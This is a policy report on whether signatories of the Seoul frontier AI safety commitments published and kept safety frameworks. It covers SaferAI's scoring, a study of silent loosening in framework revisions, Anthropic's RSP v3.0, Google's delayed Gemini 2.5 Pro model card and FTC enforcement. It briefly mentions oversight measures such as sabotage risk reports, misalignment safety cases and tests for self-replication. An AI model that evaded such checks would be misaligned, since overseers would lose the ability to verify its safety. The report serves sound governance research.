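Some of these dates are inferences. The Midas Project, a watchdog, checked the original 16 signatories soon after the deadline. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, its tracker showed that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In a press release of 19 February, The Midas Project (2025) announced that six companies had received an F. It did not name them all, but METR's index lists exactly six original signatories without a framework for severe risks: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. If these are the same six, the other ten had all published something by 19 February.

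Even among companies that published on time, the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project called the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Meta and xAI each missed at least one part of the commitment. xAI's published draft became a full policy only in August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

Nvidia's publication date comes from comparing two METR documents. The earlier one, an index, already included xAI's draft but listed Nvidia among the companies that had not published. By March 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks, one more than in the index, and Nvidia is the only addition that fits. Nvidia also had less time, since it seems to have been added to the official list only days before the deadline.

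Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) count eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, as having failed to publish a safety framework (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). METR lists six companies that had published nothing of the kind, and separately lists IBM, which had published a summary, and Samsung, which had published a device policy. If those two documents do not qualify, METR's count is also eight.

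The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, ran the most recent check, which covers only some of the signatories. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It lists Zhipu and Mistral as having signed the commitments but not published a framework, almost 16 months after the deadline. The December 2025 count is the latest for the other six signatories that had not published one.

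The index also lists Anthropic and Meta as having "substantially implemented" their frameworks, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still implementing theirs. Anthropic's rating rests on its own answers to a survey. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its framework, and reports that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission outside reviews.

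Not every published framework contains what the signatories promised. METR compared the twelve frameworks and found that nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI included all three. METR's test is slightly stricter than the Seoul text, which also allows thresholds based on estimated risk or other factors, so a few of the remaining six might still comply. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a later assessment of the same twelve companies, concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them.

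So twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework, and perhaps half of those frameworks contained the main things the signatories had promised.

### Did the deadline change what companies did?

Three companies had already completed the main task in the Seoul commitments, publishing a safety framework, before the summit. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, as METR's *Published company policies* shows, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The commitments drew on these three frameworks, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of Britain's approach to regulating AI. In the press release, OpenAI's Anna Makanju cited the company's framework as an example of the practices the commitments would promote.

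The other 13 original signatories are more informative. Seven of them published a framework by about the deadline, and the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the twelve frameworks, so at least seven, in 2025. METR already counted twelve by March, so the 2025 frameworks must have appeared in under three months, around the Paris summit. The count was still twelve in May and December. If each company had followed its own timetable, the frameworks would probably have been more spread out.

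Microsoft, for example, had accepted the general idea since the White House commitments, but its framework appeared only as the Seoul deadline arrived.

Companies that did not sign provide a rough comparison group. All twelve companies on METR's list are signatories. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two prominent developers that did not sign, had published no framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. But companies that intend to write a framework are more likely to sign a promise to write one. Magic may have published its policy before it signed, in which case signing can't have caused it.

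A deadline can also change when a company publishes without changing whether it does. If Amazon and Microsoft would have published in late 2025 anyway, the Seoul deadline only led them to publish earlier, and few new frameworks would have appeared afterwards. None appeared after March 2025, but the same would be true if the pledge had persuaded every company that was open to persuasion. The flat count therefore doesn't show whether the pledge caused companies to publish or only made them publish sooner.

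Approaching regulation may also have prompted companies to publish. A code of practice under the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, asks developers for similar documents, and a California law has required them from large developers since January 2026. Companies could have anticipated some of these rules. Regulation is a less convincing explanation for Meta, which published its framework in early 2025 and then declined to sign the EU code. Of the companies here, Meta comes closest to a reluctant firm that did what a shared pledge asked, although The Midas Project did not think it had fully complied.

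The shared deadline probably led several companies to publish earlier than they would have, and it may have prompted some that otherwise wouldn't have published. This is better evidence of an effect than anything in the record of the White House commitments, where nobody could identify a change in conduct that clearly resulted from signing. But the pledge can account for at most nine of the twelve frameworks.

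Publishing a framework is also one of the easier promises for a company to keep. It takes some staff time and invites criticism, but it does not delay a release. In the terms of the two-firm example, a company gains little by breaking this promise, and its rivals would almost certainly notice immediately. A company has more to gain by breaking a promise to stop developing a model, because stopping is expensive, and it is less likely to be caught, because outsiders may never see the test results that should have triggered the stop. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

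### The companies that missed the date

Eight signatories, including Inflection, missed the deadline and said nothing about severe risks for at least another ten months. A statement in the press release attributed to Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman mentioned discussing "our safety framework" at the upcoming French summit. In December 2025, METR still listed the company as having no framework.

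The consequences amounted to bad publicity. The Midas Project gave out its six Fs in February 2025, and the Future of Life Institute placed Mistral last among the nine companies it graded in 2026, with an overall F. By then Mistral had also signed the EU code, so it had promised a framework both there and in Seoul. Bad grades can put pressure on a company only if its customers, employees or investors care about them.

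The governments that received the promises did not visibly push for the missing documents. Rishi Sunak's British government, which had announced the promises, left office in 2024, well before the deadline. At the deadline, speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits of AI more than its risks, according to a policy brief reproduced on Longterm Wiki. The White House commitments had also lost their original sponsor by then. In Rost's terms, the nonprofits supplied information, but no authority demanded a justification or imposed a consequence.

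Some of the eight may have thought the commitments required nothing of them because they had no frontier model. That is easier to argue for IBM or Inflection than for Zhipu, which the Future of Life Institute includes among the world's leading AI companies. Naver and G42 are also some way behind the largest American developers, but both published a framework.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum were again more likely to comply. All six published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The members are larger and have more staff for this kind of work, and three of them had published frameworks before there was a deadline. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had not, so membership alone was not enough to make a company publish one.

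Eight signatories published no framework, but this did not lead the other companies to withdraw theirs. In the simple game, one firm's defection can cause all the others to defect, but a company loses little by keeping a policy on its website while Mistral has none. The eight missing frameworks are therefore better evidence about how to reach unwilling firms than about whether a pledge survives without them.

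### The Chinese signatories and China's own pledge

Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax all signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a safety framework by December 2025. Their promise was unusual because their own government was not part of the arrangement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration, which governments issued at the same summit. The three companies made their promise to Britain and South Korea, neither of which regulates them at home.

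Indifference to the risk does not obviously explain Zhipu's record. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke in the press release about the responsibility that comes with advanced AI. In October 2025 he also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. No corporate leader at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed it. The Future of Life Institute criticises Zhipu for leaving safety to government guidance. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release, but Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain that these rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophic risks.

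In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a pledge of their own, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, under the state-backed China AI Industry Alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards through red-teaming and other checks, and fix vulnerabilities promptly. An updated version in July 2025 added a promise to strengthen assessment of the risks of AI abuse in "frontier fields" and had five new signatories.

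The promises on testing overlap with those made in Seoul, but Zhang and colleagues mention no thresholds for intolerable risk in the Chinese commitments, no promise to withhold a model and no document due by a set date. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a framework that other developers are free to adopt. It does set such limits, with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing a model.

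A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. Comparing that figure with the twelve frameworks from 20 Seoul signatories does not show the effect of the deadline, because one counts evaluation results and the other counts frameworks. Many Western companies that published a framework have also been slow to publish test results. Developers that publish no results may still run tests. DeepSeek, for example, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without disclosing the evaluations.

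## What the safety frameworks promise, and how companies have revised them

The Seoul commitments left each company to write its own safety framework. Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments," in which a company commits to adding certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold.

Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model's grasp of biology could help someone create dangerous weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), it defined the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones, meant for models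 several generations away, largely undefined.

### Scoring twelve frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI measured how much the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups covering how a company identifies risks, how it decides what level of risk is acceptable, what safeguards it promises, and who makes and checks the decisions. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider".

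| Company | Overall | Governance | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
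| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median is 18 percent. The researchers chose a deliberately high standard, and they accept that a young field will fall short of industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best provision any rival had written for each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could promise much more than they do. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from outside the five companies that the researchers consider the leaders in capability. They suggest that smaller developers may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. A company with no model near a threshold loses little by promising to stop there. (SaferAI helped to write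 the framework of third-placed G42, as the researchers disclose.)

The criterion closest to the Seoul promise is whether a company commits to halt if its safeguards prove inadequate. No company scored above 50 percent on it, and eight scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest capability level but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

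Most companies also avoided numbers. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Without such figures, an outsider can seldom show that a company has exceeded its own limits.

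The scores rate only what the frameworks say, so they don't show whether companies follow them. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also become outdated quickly. For example, the top score belongs to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" show vetted red teams or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify" and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the thresholds for hacking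 ability.

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. It had promised that red-teaming would lead to updates of its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe enough), but now wrote that it might update the case "if deemed necessary". It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. The researchers lowered both companies' scores, but they caution that a company can improve its practice while simplifying its paperwork. Outsiders can't easily tell whether simpler paperwork means weaker practice unless the company explains its changes.

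### Counting the revisions

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, extended this kind of comparison to all twelve frameworks. Seven of the companies had published more than one version. For twelve revisions, Zhu matched each commitment in the old text with its counterpart in the new one, then looked for new commitments. This produced 710 entries. Commitments could be worded as strongly as "must" or as weakly as "may". A change counted as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, trigger, strength or consequence.

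Among commitments that already existed, 306 changed materially. Of those, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a section of nonbinding recommendations. The table labels all three outcomes "loosened".

| Revision | Loosened | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI, February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
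| OpenAI, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI, August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI, December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
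| Naver, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. Counting those with the strengthened ones, about 250 changes increased what companies promised and 230 reduced it. Meta's long 2026 rewrite largely explains that near balance, and without Meta, reductions outnumber increases 219 to about 180. Neither count is weighted by importance, so deleting a promise to stop training counts as much as adding a promise to hold a yearly discussion. Of the 536 commitments in the old texts, companies loosened 43 percent and strengthened 14 percent in a single revision.

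Most changes still count as weakening under several checks. Zhu classed a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but removing those 54 cases only lowers the share classed as weaker to 70 percent. Leaving out any one company gives a share between 67 and 78 percent.

Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each change in their own accounts of the revisions, such as changelogs or announcements. Meta wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so Zhu classed that change as announced. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Zhu called this change partly announced because Microsoft mentioned "adjusting" the schedule in its changelog but didn't give the direction. OpenAI once promised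 to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models, but in 2025 it reduced this to a discretionary clause on third-party testing. Zhu called changes like this one silent because OpenAI didn't mention it in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Across the eight revisions for which a company published an account, the strict rate was 64 percent (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate 30 percent (118 of 392). By the strict measure, companies left 70 percent of loosened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones unannounced. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Companies are therefore about as likely to mention loosened commitments as strengthened ones, but they seem to describe the loosened ones more vaguely.

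A redline, a copy with every edit marked, solves most of this problem. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its most extensive revision. Its account of that version ran to more than 14,000 words but left 58 of 86 material changes undisclosed by the strict measure.

Some edits came without a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file under the same label and deleted "match or" from the description of the models it covers. The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so Meta's framework now appeared to cover less than Meta had agreed to. The Seoul signatories had also promised to announce changes to their approach and give reasons. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which looks like a clear failure to keep that promise.

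California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. In the six revisions before that date, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments loosened them, compared with 72 percent in the six after it. The strict silence rate rose from 60 percent, measured on three revisions, to 67 percent, measured on five. Zhu makes no causal claim from so few cases, and the mix of companies also differs, since Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. There is no sign that the law made revisions more open, but there were too few revisions to detect a modest effect.

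The study's main weakness is that no human other than its author, Zhu, checked the coding. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and Claude models did the first pass and the independent checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also wrote the policy that accounts for 103 of the 230 loosened commitments. Repeated runs agreed closely on which commitments had changed and in what direction. They agreed less on whether a company had announced a change, and agreement for two other Claude models fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The direction of change is also much better established than the lenient silence rate, which fell from 53 to 30 percent when Zhu re-examined disputed entries, while the share of loosened commitments moved only from 77 to 75 percent.

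### Three changes and the Seoul promise

In Seoul, companies promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own thresholds. A company can loosen its framework without breaking this promise. Meta weakened its policy when it changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations," but the Seoul text had always allowed companies to deploy a dangerous model once safeguards reduced the risk enough. Changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic raise harder questions.

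OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model of "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable protection, a provision OpenAI disclosed in its changelog. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI helped to found, has made a general case for such flexibility. According to Stelling and colleagues, it notes that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Another argument is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second company prevents little harm by holding back.

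The Seoul text makes no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI could reconcile its framework with that text by setting its threshold according to the risk its model adds to what is already available. But each careless release by another developer would then make the next release look less harmful, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which also measured some risks against what others had released.

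Google DeepMind changed its threshold for a model that speeds up AI research from progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" in version 2.0 to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" in version 3.0. If DeepMind measured a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate, an outsider could have cited the old text to argue that the model had reached the threshold. Under the new text, DeepMind can reply that a doubling isn't substantial. The old threshold also covered a model that "can or has been used" to cause the acceleration, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used" this way.

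DeepMind's announcement described its revised capability levels as "sharpened". A defender could say that "e.g." marked the number as only an illustration, and that nobody has a settled way to measure the pace of AI progress. The revision makes it harder for outsiders to know when the Seoul promise applies, but it does not break the promise, which lets each company choose its thresholds.

Anthropic made the largest change. Earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model matched one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not yet in place. Under version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and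 has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic gave three reasons for revising its policy. Its tests could not establish whether some models had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And no single company could provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels; a RAND report describes the strongest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds another reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to admit it.

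If Anthropic has no lead and cannot reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level, it must not deploy the model under the Seoul promise, but it may under version 3.0. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could use its new Risk Reports, to be published every three to six months, to declare the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and still proceed. Anthropic, like OpenAI, could answer that its own model adds little to that risk.

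The promise to pause had never been absolute. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for global catastrophe. The second version of its policy extended this to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily believe Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the post argued that the natural reading of an earlier promise to delay "if needed" included no exception for when other developers refused to delay.

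### Erosion or learning?

Companies may revise a framework because they have learned that one of its rules works badly. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy updates page that it had finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month limit. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the limit to six months so that staff would not rush. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area had not established the safety margin the policy called for. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

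In the first of these cases, the company relaxed a requirement after missing it, and the timing of other revisions also gives grounds for scepticism. Anthropic excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. On 10 February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of its framework, it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It no longer promises the "affirmative case" on misalignment risks that the lower threshold would have required. xAI similarly removed thresholds that Grok 4 had already exceeded.

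But companies also tend to discover a rule's faults when they first have to apply it, so the timing fits both explanations. Anthropic also responded to the threshold it was approaching. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

Learning should sometimes lead a company to tighten its rules, as it did in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, which strengthened ten existing commitments and loosened six. Zhu finds the overall pattern harder to explain as innocent oversight, because people who merely overlooked details when writing changelogs should omit improvements as often as retreats. Zhu does not claim that anyone intended to hide anything, and suggests that staff may be more eager to describe what they have just built. On the lenient measure, improvements and retreats go unmentioned about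 equally often, which weakens the argument further.

Anthropic's record is the clearest evidence of which promises survive revision. The company says its policy pushed it to build classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons, and that it met the ASL-3 standard at reasonable cost. Version 3.0 of the policy kept those safeguards but dropped the promise to stop even if rivals did not. Keeping that promise might have lost Anthropic its position, and the company replaced it with promises to publish Risk Reports and a list of safety goals.

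Williams and Freund think dropping the pause promise and explaining why was Anthropic's best available choice. They say it could otherwise have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research, or kept the promise and used its exception, which would have rewarded it for understating how much risk it added. They still criticise the result, arguing that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted governments to act, while a report that admits unacceptable risk will not cause the same reaction. They also say Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

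The new policy is in some ways closer to the conditional promises that can sustain cooperation between two rivals. Anthropic commits to a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not follow, whereas now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. As in the stag hunt, two firms that each wait for the other to move first will stay at the low level, even if neither breaks a promise.

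### Can a company break a promise that it may rewrite?

A company that expects to cross one of its thresholds can rewrite the threshold, then release the model in full compliance. Zhu warns that an auditor who checks conduct against the current text will accept every earlier loosening as the new baseline. On this view, a framework is a default that the company sets for itself and makes public. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its framework that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, a freedom it would also have without a framework.

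One reason to think the frameworks differ from a purely private policy is that revising them publicly has consequences for the company. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments after version 3.0, and the company felt obliged to explain itself at length. But those consequences depend on how much others expect of the company. xAI has revised its framework four times without explaining any of the changes.

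The other reason is that a signatory cannot edit the Seoul text. A company can change its thresholds, but it has still promised not to deploy a model whose risk exceeds them and to explain any changes. Someone could therefore use the Seoul commitments to judge a revised framework, which would be impossible if each company had acted alone. Anthropic did not mention those commitments when it announced version 3.0, and Williams and Freund did not test the new policy against them. They and Anthropic discussed the policy as the company's own to change.

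## When a signatory misses a promise: Gemini 2.5 Pro and what followed

In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that, according to its critics, its promises required. Unlike companies that revise their frameworks, Google had not changed what it had promised.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025, about six weeks after the Paris summit, and called it a preview. It did not publish a model card at the time. On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in Fortune that critics saw a breach of Google's promises to the US government and at an international summit. Transformer quoted the Seoul commitments, in which Google promised to "publicly report" its models' capabilities and limitations and "provide public transparency" on how it assessed risks and what it found.

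Google could not easily argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak for the commitments to cover, because its own announcement had described the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". Transformer took that description as enough to show that the commitments applied.

Google published the first document, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. In it, the company said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that it would publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, "including one coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day that the card was six pages long and that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, found its account of the safety tests "meager". A Google spokesperson told them that any suggestion the company had gone back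 on its commitments was "inaccurate".

Google's explanation depends on not counting a preview as a release. The promises set no specific deadline for a report, so a company can say it always meant to publish when the final version was ready. Some delay is also defensible, since a launch-day deadline gives testers a reason to hurry. But anyone could use the preview, so any harm the model might do was possible from the first day. If previews don't count, a company can also postpone its report for as long as it calls the model a preview.

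The delay mattered mostly because Google had promised to test models before release as well as report on them, and outsiders couldn't check the testing without the report. Critics noticed the missing model card within two weeks, but Transformer pointed out that without it, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had run any safety evaluations at all.

On 9 May Google updated the card. It still promised the technical report in the opening note, but the sentence about regular reports on dangerous capabilities was gone. Google may have decided to put those results in the technical report instead. By 27 June, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025) directed readers to a published technical report on the 2.5 series. Google had therefore delivered the main document it promised, roughly three months after the model's public release.

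On 29 August the activist group PauseAI released an open letter from 60 British parliamentarians of several parties, which it had given to TIME in advance. The signatories, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent", and asked Google to clarify its commitment. They based their criticism on the Seoul commitments, including the promise to disclose whether outsiders such as government safety institutes had taken part in testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

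### What the lapses cost

OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and xAI released Grok 4 in July without a model card. Howays' *60 UK MPs Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledges* (2025), a brief digest of the coverage, treats the delays at OpenAI and xAI as part of the same pattern.

OpenAI's excuse relied on the scope of the promise, and Google's relied on its timing. xAI had less room for an excuse because it had promised in its own framework to share evaluation results.

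All three seem to have suffered only bad publicity. The British parliamentarians signed their letter as individuals, so they lacked a committee's power to summon witnesses. The British government, which had received the Seoul promises, does not appear to have publicly demanded an explanation.

Google's later conduct gives some sign of improvement. In *Gemini 2.5*, a post from its May 2025 developer conference, Google said it was taking extra time to run more frontier safety evaluations and consult safety experts on Deep Think, a reasoning mode for the same model, because the mode was "defining the frontier". The criticism in April may have contributed, but Google would have said the same thing if it had already planned to be careful with its strongest system.

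### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

The White House and Seoul texts set no penalty for breaking a pledge, but US consumer protection law may provide one. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In the week of the first White House signing, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) that the FTC could use Section 5 against companies that broke their pledges.

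Its main precedent was another voluntary scheme. Under the Safe Harbor programme, and later Privacy Shield, American companies could choose to follow a set of privacy principles when they moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply, and in 2014 it approved orders against 14 of them at once. It has also challenged companies over their claims to follow the advertising industry's own codes.

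To win such a case, the agency ordinarily has to show a material representation, omission or promise that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, according to comments to the FTC from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. "Material" means likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

Suppose an AI company writes on its product page that outside experts test every new model for biological risks before release. A hospital chooses the product partly for that reason. The company then releases a model that no outsider has tested, and leaves the sentence on the page. The FTC could show that the company made a definite, false statement to customers, and argue with some confidence that customers cared about it.

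Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a harder case at each step. Google made its promises to governments, so the FTC would first have to connect them to consumers. Kelley Drye thought this was possible for the 2023 pledges because company officials had affirmed them publicly at the White House. Several companies, including Google, had then described the pledges on their own websites. In the law firm's view, a promise in a blog post or at a public event counts just as one in a privacy policy does.

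The FTC would next have to show that Google's conduct contradicted the promise. The vague wording helps Google here, though perhaps less than a contract lawyer would expect. The agency judges a statement by its "net impression" on an ordinary consumer, including what it implies. A consumer told that Google publishes safety reports on its new models might well assume that each report comes out with the model. Google would answer that it published a report within three weeks and a fuller one by June.

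Materiality looks like the weakest part. Few people choose a chatbot by reading its model card, and Google could say that no customer would have acted differently if the card had appeared on the first day. A business that buys a model for sensitive work might have acted differently, and the FTC would probably need evidence from such customers.

Kelley Drye predicted in 2023 that the FTC "probably will" find ways to enforce the pledges. DiResta (2026) reviewed the agency's recent AI cases in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, and none concerned a broken safety pledge.

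### An order not to deceive again

Even a successful case might change little, because the usual remedy for a first offence is an order not to repeat it. For example, the FTC alleged that Workado had overstated how accurately its tool detected AI-written text in everyday writing, when the company had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic work. The final order bars Workado from making false, misleading or unsupported claims, which the law already prohibited.

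Companies are mostly fined for breaking such an order. For example, the FTC order that Google accepted in 2011 over Buzz, its short-lived social network, required it to run a privacy programme and submit to outside audits for 20 years. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking, and the earlier order made that penalty possible. An order can therefore add verification and raise the penalty for a second breach, but the penalty for a first breach is close to zero. In the two-firm example, it had to exceed 2 to keep both firms in line.

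The FTC does obtain money in some first cases, as DiResta's examples show. A media company agreed to pay $880,000 over an advertising service that supposedly listened to people's conversations but actually resold email lists. The operators of FBA Machine, which promised buyers large incomes from AI-run online shops, accepted a $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended because they could not pay. These sellers took customers' money by making false claims. It would be much harder to identify what users lost because a free report was published three weeks late.

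The remedy has another weakness when the false statement is a promise, because a company can comply with an order against misrepresentation by changing its words instead of its conduct. If the FTC ordered Google not to misstate its safety reporting, Google could comply by publishing on time or by promising nothing about timing. The framework revisions show how readily companies change their promises. A company that has only said it may do something deceives hardly anyone by not doing it. Deception law, unlike the Seoul text, can make a company keep a promise for as long as the promise stands, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

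The FTC's priorities can also shift. In 2024 it obtained an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025 the agency's two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to set that order aside. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), they found that Rytr had not violated Section 5 and that the order conflicted with President Trump's AI policy. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the FTC to review its past cases and undo those that unduly burdened innovation.

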